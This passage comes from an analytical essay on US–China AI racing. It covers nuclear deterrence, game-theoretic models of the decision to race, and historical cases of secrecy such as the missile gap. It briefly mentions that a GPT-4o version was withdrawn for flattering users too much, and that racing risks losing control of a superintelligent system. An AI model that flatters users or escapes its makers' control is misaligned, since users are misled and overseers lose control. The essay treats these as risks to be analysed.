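So attack probably has the advantage for now against organisations with ordinary defences, as the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve would predict. This doesn't establish that it has the advantage in war between states. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) shows how many things people mean by the balance, including the temptation to attack, the cost of attacking and the damage done, and questions whether a single verdict is of much use. Crimes against badly run companies are evidence about the cost of attacking. A general would need to know whether an intrusion would disable the enemy's radar at a particular time, and could hardly find out without trying. Fearon thinks this uncertainty might help a little to keep the peace, because if each side suspects that the other has got into its systems,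 neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work. He adds that if only one side could get into the other's systems, and could also clear intruders out of its own, its conventional forces would gain a great deal, at least for a while.

### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

For two nuclear powers, the most important part of the offence–defence balance is whether either could attack without suffering nuclear retaliation. Each side relies on weapons that the other cannot find in time, mainly missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers. Rendall and colleagues record the fear that advanced AI might locate and destroy both the submarines and the launchers, or might run a missile defence that lets nothing through. AI might locate them by combining faint signals from sonar, satellites and other sensors faster and better than human analysts can. A state with either capability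 would have the decisive advantage that makes a race to superintelligence look urgent.

Fearon describes the nuclear revolution as the ability to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy by comparison, yet its nuclear forces make it very hard to invade. To undo this, AI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and Fearon argues that neither is likely.

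A disarming strike would need many things to go right at once. The attacker would have to find and destroy several submarines at the same moment, along with the road-mobile launchers, any bombers in the air or in hiding, and any buried stores of weapons. Every sensor, missile and crew would have to work as planned. As a rough illustration, if a strike needed 1,000 independent steps and each worked 999 times in 1,000, the whole strike would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. Fearon also argues that nobody can rehearse such an attack realistically, so a leader would have no sound way to estimate the odds, however good the AI advice.

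The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. Decoys multiply the objects that the attacker's sensors have to tell apart, and Fearon cites Edward Geist's argument that this problem may be too hard for any computer. If a commander chooses where to send forces by tossing a coin in private, no AI has the information it would need to predict the choice. Against hacking, a state can physically disconnect its command systems from outside networks ("air-gapping") and rely on printed tables of random codes. Even if hackers disabled the command system, the effect would be temporary unless a physical attack followed. One of Fearon's colleagues suggested that if the oceans ever became transparent to sensors, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy anti-submarine force could follow.

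Missile defence looks harder still. An attacker can add missiles and decoys, or use weapons that change course unpredictably. Garfinkel and Dafoe's missile model, which concerns a single warship, supports Fearon here, because it suggests that more missiles get through when both sides build up. In the nuclear case, those missiles are the retaliation that deters a first strike, so it is good for peace if missiles have the advantage over defences. Nuclear weapons can also be delivered without missiles. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences, and Fearon mentions that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities.

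Fearon's argument has limits, some of which he states himself. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. His conclusion applies to states that have arranged their forces well, and China, with its smaller arsenal, may feel less sure than the United States that it has done so. New submarines also take years to build, so if AI improved the attacker's sensors quickly, the countermeasures might not be ready for a time. But the attacker would have to build a good deal of hardware too, which would probably give the defender time to respond. Some of the countermeasures are also frightening. Missiles that need no contact after launch are harder to hack, but nobody can call them back, and a hidden bomb in a foreign port would be a disaster if anyone found it.

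Fearon guesses that AI will favour defence on the conventional battlefield, because better surveillance and aim most endanger the side that has to cross open ground. He allows that the first side to exploit AI in conventional war might seize some marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

### If leaders believe otherwise

Deterrence depends on what leaders think will happen. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that their beliefs about AI matter more to stability than the true state of the technology. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that fears of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon partly agrees. He doubts that any leader would coolly plan a disarming strike, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other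 is about to try one. Such fears could also strengthen the case for a preventive attack.

Fearon's best argument is that an attacker cannot be confident a disarming strike would work, because nobody can test one. The argument is less helpful here because the intended victim cannot be confident that the strike would fail, and has much more to lose by being wrong. If the rival's AI programme is closed, the victim will not hear about the rival's doubts, the sensors that failed in trials or the engineers who called the plan absurd. It will have to judge from the rival's budget, the rival's public boasts and whatever its own spies pick up.

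### Which of the four situations fits

Outsiders mostly cannot tell offensive AI from defensive AI. This conclusion is fairly firm because the difficulty comes from the technology itself, and better satellites would not reduce it much. The conclusion rules out the two situations in which a state can show good faith through its choice of weapons.

Whether AI favours attack is less certain and depends on the kind of conflict. Attack seems to have the advantage in cyberspace, at least against ordinary targets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that it also has the advantage in biology. Defence probably has the advantage on land, and nuclear retaliation will very likely remain possible. War between the United States and China depends above all on nuclear retaliation, so the best fit is Jervis's second situation, the milder dilemma of European states with strong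 fortresses and armies that could be meant for attack or defence. Confidence in this judgement is moderate for the technology as it stands in December 2026, and lower for any future superintelligence.

Leaders could still behave as if they were in the first, doubly dangerous situation, as Europe's leaders did before 1914 after misjudging what machine guns would do. Even a small real shift towards attack might do disproportionate harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack, and finds that they fare worst when attack has an intermediate advantage, because they then have to arm heavily to deter each other and the wars that break out are large. The clearest sign that AI had put states in the first situation would be evidence that one side could track most of the other's submarines and mobile launchers for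 weeks at a time, but a state with this ability would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

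## The decision to race as a game

A government that cannot tell how advanced a rival's AI programme is, or what it is for, still has to decide how fast to develop its own. It can hurry and accept a greater risk of accidents, or go slower and hope the rival does the same. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices, where the best move depends on what others do. Since 2024, several groups have used it to study whether two states that fear each other are bound to race for AGI.

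Analysts who model the decision to race as a game disagree mostly about which of two games the states are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or coordination game, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it expects the other to race. The difference matters for closed programmes because a state in a prisoner's dilemma that chooses only once will race however much it knows about its rival. In a trust dilemma it might hold back, but only if it has some reason to think that the rival will too.

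### RAND's model

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a simple model of the AGI race. In the model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and acceleration, which means giving less priority to reducing risk.

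The country that gets there first receives a payoff A. The other receives B, which is smaller but still positive, because a latecomer can adopt AGI after somebody else has built it. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than a half. And if either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the added danger of misuse, loss of control or war between great powers. The expected payoffs are then:

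| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | Each gets (A + B)/2 | Country 1 gets xA + (1 − x)B − c; country 2 gets (1 − x)A + xB − c |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | Country 1 gets (1 − x)A + xB − c; country 2 gets xA + (1 − x)B − c | Each gets (A + B)/2 − c |

Suppose country 2 holds back. If country 1 accelerates, its chance of winning rises from a half to 1 − x. This improvement is worth g = (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating also makes country 1 lose c, so it benefits only if g is larger than c. Now suppose country 2 accelerates. Both countries then lose c whatever country 1 does, so country 1 gains g by accelerating too, and the size of c does not affect its decision.

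The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if g exceeds c, and a trust dilemma if c exceeds g. Take A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, which makes g = 12. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows the real ones. One country's payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **c = 8: hold back** | 70 | 50 |
| **c = 8: accelerate** | 74 | 62 |
| **c = 20: hold back** | 70 | 38 |
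| **c = 20: accelerate** | 62 | 50 |

With a shared cost of 8, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so they end up with 62 each when they could have had 70. With a shared cost of 20, each does best to copy the other. They can settle at 70 each if neither accelerates or at 50 each if both do, and neither country can improve on either outcome by changing course alone. A race does more damage at the higher shared cost, but there the countries can avoid it.

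### How confident a state has to be

Abraham and colleagues do not work out how much confidence restraint requires, but it can be derived from their payoff table. Let q be the chance, in one government's estimation, that the rival will hold back. By accelerating, the government gains g whatever the rival does. It also brings on a cost of c that it could have avoided, but only if the rival was going to hold back, which has probability q. The government should therefore hold back only if qc is greater than g, or

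q > g/c

With g = 12 and c = 20, a government has to be more than 60 per cent confident that its rival will show restraint. If c were 120, the threshold would be 10 per cent. If c were 8, it would be 150 per cent, so no assurance would be enough. The threshold never falls to zero, so even a state that expects a race to be ruinous will join one if it is certain the rival is racing.

Secrecy can lower q, a government's estimate of the chance that its rival will show restraint. Suppose that c is 20 and that a government able to see a fair amount of its rival's programme puts this chance at 70 per cent. The rival then closes its laboratories, perhaps only to keep out thieves, and the estimate drops to 50 per cent. The government should now accelerate, although the rival has not sped up and nobody has changed their mind about the dangers. Closure would have mattered much less if the danger had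 been small or enormous. At c = 8 the government would already have been racing, and at c = 120 it would have held back at either estimate.

Closure may also increase g. If the loser of the race can buy, copy or download much of what the winner has made, B is close to A and there is less to race for. In the example, raising B from 40 to 70 reduces g from 12 to 6 and lowers the required confidence from 60 to 30 per cent. A state that keeps its models and methods to itself lowers B, so its rival has more to fear from losing and less evidence about what that state is doing.

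Each government also has to consider what the other expects of it. Washington might think Beijing is 70 per cent likely to hold back, but if Beijing puts the chance of Washington's restraint at only 40 per cent, Beijing will accelerate and Washington will have misjudged it. This is why Abraham and colleagues stress common knowledge of the risks, which requires both sides to know the danger and each to know that the other knows it.

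### Repeated choices

Governments can revise their AI policies every year, so a model with a single choice is unrealistic. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a version with many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, and the countries collect an interim return from the ordinary AI they have built so far. The return is C for each if both hold back, D for each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. When AGI arrives, the game ends with the payoffs already described.

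If each country has to fix its pace for good at the start, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × (g − c) < C − F

In a trust dilemma the left-hand side is negative, so restraint can survive even if a country that accelerates alone earns somewhat more before AGI arrives. In a prisoner's dilemma the left-hand side is positive, so restraint survives only if a country earns more from steady development than from accelerating alone. With g = 12, c = 8 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, it would have to earn about 0.44 more per round. That margin is small, but the actual difference could easily favour accelerating, since a country that develops faster will often have better products to sell.

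Restraint has better prospects if countries can react to each other. Suppose that both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for ever. Game theorists call this a "grim trigger". Rearranged, RAND's condition for restraint to last is

c + (p/(1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p)g + p(F − D)

If interim returns are the same at either pace, the condition simplifies to c > (1 − p)g. A country that cheats gets a head start only if AGI arrives before the other country responds, but the added danger lasts for the rest of the game. With g = 12 and c = 8, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when played once, but when it is repeated, restraint lasts as long as the chance of AGI in any round is below two-thirds.

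The threat works only if somebody notices the cheating. RAND's condition assumes that the victim finds out after one round. If the victim finds out after n rounds, the same reasoning gives c > (1 − pⁿ)g. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, the agreement in the example survives a delay of ten rounds but not eleven. With a 20 per cent chance, it survives a delay of only four. A closed programme that hides its acceleration for long enough can therefore undo an otherwise self-enforcing agreement, and the permissible delay gets shorter as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues keep p fixed, though they note that the chance of AGI may rise as knowledge builds up.

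In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play. He begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, each of which makes the competition worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when he includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) and the spread of dangerous systems.

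Root's result on repetition is probably compatible with the grim trigger's, although the two look like opposites. The prospect of later punishment restrains a state only if its victim will still be able to punish it. A wonder weapon or a successful first strike might take that ability away. In both RAND papers, a large danger that both sides share favours restraint.

### The case for a trust dilemma

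*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that people who want to race can't show that the prize outweighs the shared danger just by arguing that the prize is larger, because a larger prize brings larger dangers with it. The paper accepts two assumptions that advocates of a race to superintelligence usually make: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are reasonably rational, know what is at stake and put their own survival first.

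Katzke and Futerman argue that racing creates three dangers. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and control is likely to be hardest during the very rapid jump in ability that a decisive lead would require. Even a system that stayed under control would give enormous power to the few people in charge of it. They think an American project meant to protect liberal democracy might well end it, for example by making a coup much easier.

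These dangers make a mutual race worse than mutual restraint, but that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a state must also prefer mutual restraint to racing while its rival holds back. The dangers do give it a strong reason to, because a state that raced alone could still provoke an attack, lose control of its system or lose its constitution. But whether that reason is sufficient depends on the size of the risks, and Katzke and Futerman go too far when they suggest that any "non-negligible" probability of such disasters would be enough. In RAND's terms, c has to exceed g, and a small risk of disaster may not outweigh a very large prize.

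Their payoff table also contains what is almost certainly a slip. It correctly gives each state 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Read in the usual way, however, it gives 2 to a state that cooperates alone and 0 to a state that defects alone. A state would then do better by cooperating whatever its rival did, and there would be no dilemma. The text instead describes a game in which a state should defect if its rival does. If the 2 and the 0 are swapped, the table matches the text, and a state should cooperate whenever it puts the chance of its rival cooperating above 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

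That low figure fits the paper's claim that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. Another of its examples requires much more confidence in the rival's restraint. In it, America sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America refrains. America regards the two outcomes as equally disastrous, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure of Chinese restraint. The example leaves out the risks of war and of tyranny at home. If those added another 15 percentage points to the danger of building, the required confidence would fall to 75 per cent and America would hold back. The paper can therefore support a requirement of 11 per cent or of 90, depending on how dangerous racing is for the state that does it.

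Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a trust dilemma more gradually. They begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and revise them three times:

| | Races alone | Both hold back | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supporters' view** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **After counting the risks of a race** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **After doubting the decisive advantage** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
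| **After adding the gains from cooperation** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

A mutual race has a lower payoff in this game because it would increase several largely independent dangers, so solving one would leave the others. Even AI that did exactly what its makers intended could be acquired by people who would misuse it, or could provoke a preventive war. Racing would also damage the safety research meant to make it tolerable. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, or to use it in their own work, before a more capable one replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous system are also of little use if a government is unwilling to stop.

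They doubt that a state could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. It might need to be, say, fifteen steps ahead of its rivals when it can only manage one or two. Rivals that are behind can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Sudden AI self-improvement might produce a bigger lead, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result.

These two revisions are not enough to make restraint attractive. After them, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races, so it has no reason to risk restraint. The game becomes a trust dilemma only in the last row, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because they think cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would reduce the risks and bring benefits of its own. Critics who consider cooperation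 hopeless will reject this step. But the table probably understates the case against racing alone, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract the risks only when both states race. In RAND's model, even a lone racer exposes everybody to the shared cost.

The last row would require confidence of more than a third. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their numbers matters. The order determines the type of game but not how much trust the game requires.

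Robin Young argues in *Who's Driving?* (2025) that shared investments in safety become more valuable as more countries take part, which is one reason to think that cooperation could bring such gains. If each state earns a bonus b when they hold back together, the confidence required in RAND's game falls to g/(c + b). With g = 12 and c = 8, a bonus of 12 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma that requires 60 per cent confidence. This works only if a state that races loses the bonus, and published safety research would benefit that state too.

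### If the race has already begun

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe will restrain nobody once a race is under way. In Tan's model two players decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays an investment I and, with probability π, gets a safe system of value V. The other keeps a share S of the prize, with S close to zero. With probability 1 − π the system goes wrong and both lose D. The expected payoffs are

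Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. The player will therefore deploy whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. Deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds a higher threshold, (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because rational players deploy there even though they expect to lose by it.

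Suppose that I is 10, π is 0.8, the follower gets nothing and a disaster causes a loss of 100. Players will deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, though deploying does not break even until AGI is worth 37.5. If the loss is 1,000, they still deploy at 12.5, but the break-even value rises to 262.5, so a larger loss widens the suicide region without deterring anyone from deploying.

This is consistent with RAND's result that a large enough danger makes restraint stable, because the same cancellation occurs in RAND's game whenever the rival accelerates and c becomes unavoidable. Tan acknowledges that the two analyses have different starting points. Abraham and colleagues ask what states would do before a race begins, while Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default. In Tan's game, the follower can only wait for somebody else's AGI, and there is no outcome in which nobody deploys. The argument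 is therefore sound for a state that is sure its rival will keep accelerating. It doesn't show that either the United States or China should be sure of this, and China's public behaviour suggests that it is not sprinting.

The result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the follower in the example kept 40 per cent of the prize, both thresholds would be 62.5 and the suicide region would disappear. Since nuclear retaliation will probably remain possible, the loser of a real race might well keep its independence and a fair share of the benefits. Tan recommends sharing the prize and making whoever deploys unsafe AGI liable for the damage. Between states, however, no court could enforce that liability.

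Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no opponent is certain to race and that a state's own choice affects the odds, though they take no position on what a state should do if its opponent were certain to race. RAND's one-shot game leaves out the effect of one state's choice on the other because neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. Suppose that c is 20 and that the rival is 50 per cent likely to hold back if it sees restraint, but only 10 per cent likely if it sees racing. Holding back is then worth 54 and accelerating 51.2, so restraint is the better choice even though the rival's chance of holding back is below the usual threshold of 60 per cent. But a rival can respond only to restraint it sees, so a state that holds back in secret gives up this advantage and leaves both sides in the original game.

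In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that going faster could make the world more stable, because the danger comes largely from a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other. A shorter period might contain fewer crises, but it would also leave less time to detect cheating or respond to it, which weakens the threat that sustains restraint in the repeated game. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that haste is already leading developers to cut corners and could end in accidents, misuse or war. His view seems more persuasive, because governments can reduce ambiguity without rushing by sharing more information with each other.

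### Unequal states, and who is choosing

Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries are alike. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and models a frontrunner and a laggard. Each can pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The model yields four possible "worlds": both states race, both pause, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races.

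Their formulas show how the last of these can happen. Suppose that the winner takes everything, that there is little doubt superintelligence is possible, and that the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both sides behaved alike. If a catastrophe would be more than about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win would be good, the frontrunner prefers to pause even if the laggard races, because its lead lets it give up some speed. The laggard joins the pause only if that ratio is above about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Between those two values, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard keeps racing. An American president who took this model seriously might be willing to pause and still doubt that China would do the same.

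Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments agree on how dangerous acceleration is. If one government thinks c is 20 and the other thinks it is 8, the second will race, and the first will race too if it knows what the second believes. A government therefore can't be confident that a rival will hold back unless it is confident that the rival is afraid. Beijing's public dismissals of existential risk make that harder for Washington.

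Fear can even speed up a race if each side trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium", equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two safety estimates. In the earlier example, a state that thinks its own AGI is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent gains a premium of 10, which cancels the cost of investing. Both states can believe that their own AGI is safer, and closed laboratories would make that belief hard to correct.

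Leaders decide whether a country races, and their interests may differ from their citizens'. Roussel and colleagues mention the American electoral cycle, which rewards presidents for results within four years. A leader who gave only half weight to disasters that happen after leaving office would treat a c of 20 as 10. That is below g, so the leader would face a prisoner's dilemma even if the country faced a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a drawback of winning, but a ruler who expected to hold that power might count it as a benefit. This weakens their argument most for states in which one person or party already faces few checks.

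In the RAND model, governments set the pace and companies follow, but in practice companies compete with domestic rivals as well as foreign ones. Rendall and colleagues point out that regulation can sometimes stop such a race to the bottom within a country, but that stopping one between countries is much harder. A government that wants to hold back therefore has to restrain its own companies first, and some of them resist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed certain regulations by arguing that they would hurt America in the race with China.

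From abroad, a company's haste may look like its government's policy. If a country has five leading laboratories and each is independently 90 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all five do is 59 per cent. In the RAND example with c at 20, that is just below the level at which the rival would hold back.

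## What secrecy does to a rival's estimates, speed and care

In RAND's game, a state that closes its laboratories can set off a race just by making its rival less confident that the state will show restraint. This assumes that the rival guesses pessimistically when it lacks information, as the United States did at least twice between 1939 and 1961, at great expense. But some scholars who model technology races find that rivals may take more care when they know less about each other. There are also sound reasons to keep parts of an AI programme secret.

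### The German bomb and the missile gap

In August 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilárd wrote to President Roosevelt to urge work on an atomic bomb. Their fear of a German bomb was reasonable, because German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American national income in its most expensive year. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) explains that the Americans were racing nobody for most of the project. German leaders had considered a similar effort and decided against it in June 1942. They expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, their chief nuclear physicist, also could not rule out that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere.

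The Manhattan Project continued after news reached Los Alamos that there was no German bomb programme to deter. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist there, heard this from a British colleague in the autumn of 1944 and resigned. He was the only scientist to do so, and a threat of deportation kept him from telling the others why. One reader of Belfield's essay replied that the others had access to the same information. By that autumn the project had a large staff and budget, and the United States was still at war with Japan. Information about a rival seems most useful before a government commits to a race.

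The second mistake concerned intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". In November the Gaither Report, a secret study for the president, warned of a "missile gap". If the estimates had been right, Soviet missiles could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. An earlier scare about bombers had followed a similar course.

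| | American estimate of Soviet forces | Actual Soviet forces | American forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Long-range bombers, mid-1950s** | Hundreds | 30 M-4 bombers in 1956; 93 ever built | Over 2,500 |
| **ICBMs** | Several hundred, perhaps by 1959 and almost certainly by 1960–61 | 4 in 1961 | About 40 in 1961 |

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, had worked for years on the danger of a Soviet surprise attack. When he saw the corrected count of Soviet missiles in 1961, he changed his mind about both Soviet strength and Soviet aims. The Soviet Union could have built many more missiles during the roughly three years when such a force might have disarmed the United States, but it had not tried. A greedy state would probably have taken that chance. Soviet secrecy had therefore hidden the best available evidence that Moscow was not planning a first strike.

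American secrecy also prolonged the mistake. Analysts in the Army and Navy doubted the high estimates, but officials sidelined them, and the government classified the corrected estimate above "top secret". *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* observes that planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders may judge the same uncertainty differently even within one government. If only a few of them are allowed to see the evidence, the others cannot correct their errors.

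Disclosure also carried risks. Khrushchev had been bluffing from weakness, and in October 1961 an American official, Roswell Gilpatric, exposed the bluff in a public speech showing that the United States knew the missile gap did not exist. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier, and the speech came in the middle of a Soviet party congress. Belfield thinks Soviet leaders took it as a deliberate humiliation. Nine days later they tested the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded, and the episode may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. A government may reassure its rival by revealing its own limits, but probably not by exposing the rival's.

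Secrecy seems to make errors larger in both directions, and these cases do not prove that it usually leads to overestimates. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it took four. Belfield accepts that the essay is a warning rather than a survey of all such races, and that the scientists of 1939 were arguably right to act on what they knew. But governments that fear disaster plan for the upper end of the range of estimates, so a wider range still means more arms.

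A rival may not believe what a state discloses. President Nixon publicly ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the United States signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. Soviet leaders assumed the Americans would cheat and went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history. An announcement that the other side cannot check may build little more trust than silence would.

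Fear of a rival can also make developers less careful. Miles Brundage, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies in 2025 that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers were getting days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes had months. Brundage thinks better testing procedures explain only part of the change, since companies were still releasing models with faults they could easily have found. OpenAI, for instance, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much.

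This is evidence about competition more than about secrecy, because the companies can at least try one another's products. But a promise to be as careful as one's competitors depends on what one believes about them, and two closed national programmes would largely be guessing about each other.

### The case for closure

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a closed American programme in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that American laboratories guarded their secrets so poorly that they were in effect giving those secrets to China. In his view, a secure lead of a year or two, rather than a month or two, would give the United States time to make superintelligence safe. He also expected the government to take over the work in some form by 2027 or 2028.

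Some more recent defences of secrecy are narrower. Brundage opposes an unrestrained race, but he wants the five or ten most capable AI projects to meet a common standard of security. Neither the United States nor China would gain if terrorists or a small state stole a powerful model. He suggests that each might want the other's laboratories to be secure against theft, just as each would rather the other kept its nuclear weapons under firm control. This is probably the best argument for closure, and it doesn't require either state to hide its progress from the other.

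Secrecy may also prevent a close race from starting. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) contrasts Sputnik with South Africa's nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower did not treat satellites as urgent until the Soviet Union publicly launched one. The United States then put its own into orbit within four months. South Africa worked in secret from 1971, assembled its first bomb in 1979 and had six by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to stop selling it nuclear fuel, but no rival started a programme in response.

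The comparison applies less well to a large AI power. South Africa was trying to avoid punishment by much stronger states, not racing them. It could also hide that it had a weapon at all. China and the United States each know that the other has an advanced AI industry, so closure can hide only how far each has got.

Another argument is that a state can protect its laboratories by hiding them. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Brundage, lists concealment as one way to make an attack look unlikely to succeed. This is a reasonable precaution, but an attacker who can't tell which data centre matters might hit several.

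Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a large lead, which might deter rivals from racing or attacking, but only if they know about it. A state that wants to deter its rivals therefore has to reveal something, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953. Khrushchev later tried to deter the Americans with missiles he did not have, and they responded by building more than 1,000 of their own by 1965. A state could perhaps show what its AI can do while hiding how it works, though a convincing demonstration might alarm the rival into speeding up.

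Leads also tend to be short. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, and Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The Soviet Union began building up its missile force within about five years of the American sprint. Brundage expected other states to stay close behind the United States in AI, limited mainly by computing power, because the leading companies were years away from keeping out skilled government hackers. A state that steals a rival's secrets learns how far the rival has got without revealing its own progress, and the rival may not even know of the theft.

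### Whether rivals who see each other take more care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) concludes that more information can make a race to build AI more dangerous. In its model, each team has a capability x, set by chance between 0 and µ, and then chooses a level of precaution s, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

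A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team regards its rival's success as no better than a disaster. When the parameter µ is large, ability matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows only its own capability. Each then does best to choose

s = x/(1 + e)

up to a maximum of 1. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it can afford to be careful. A weak team takes more risks.

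Now suppose that each also knows the other's capability, and that the leader has x and the laggard y. To overtake a leader that chooses s, the laggard has to reduce its own precautions to just below s − (x − y), which is also its chance of success if it wins. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worth the risk as long as s − (x − y) is no more than (1 − e)s. The most careful choice the leader can make without tempting the laggard to overtake is

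s = (x − y)/e

again up to a maximum of 1. The leader's care now depends on the size of its lead, whereas before it depended on its own strength.

With µ = 2 and full enmity (e = 1), a leader with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.6 if neither team can see the other's capability, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If both teams can see each other's capability and the laggard has 0.9, the leader chooses only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. If the laggard has 0.2 instead, the leader takes every precaution and the risk disappears. In general, as long as neither formula has reached its maximum, openness makes the result safer when the leader is more than 1 + e times as capable as the laggard. That threshold is twice the laggard's capability at full enmity and one and a half times at half that enmity.

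Averaging over all the possible pairs of capabilities gives the following chances of disaster:

| | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither team knows any capability, even its own** | 0% | 0% |
| **Each knows only its own** | 33% | 56% |
| **Each knows both** | 42% | 42% |

Total ignorance is safest, but no government can achieve it by closing its laboratories, because closure hides a programme from the rival but not from the government running it. The realistic choice is between the last two rows. Openness raises the risk in the first example and lowers it in the second, so this model does not show that secrecy is generally safer.

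The same formulas support the argument about third parties. With e = 1 and µ = 2, adding a third team while capabilities are secret raises the risk from 33 to 50 per cent, whereas letting the two original teams see each other's capabilities raises it only to 42 per cent. In this example, a leak that creates a new competitor is more harmful than disclosure between existing ones.

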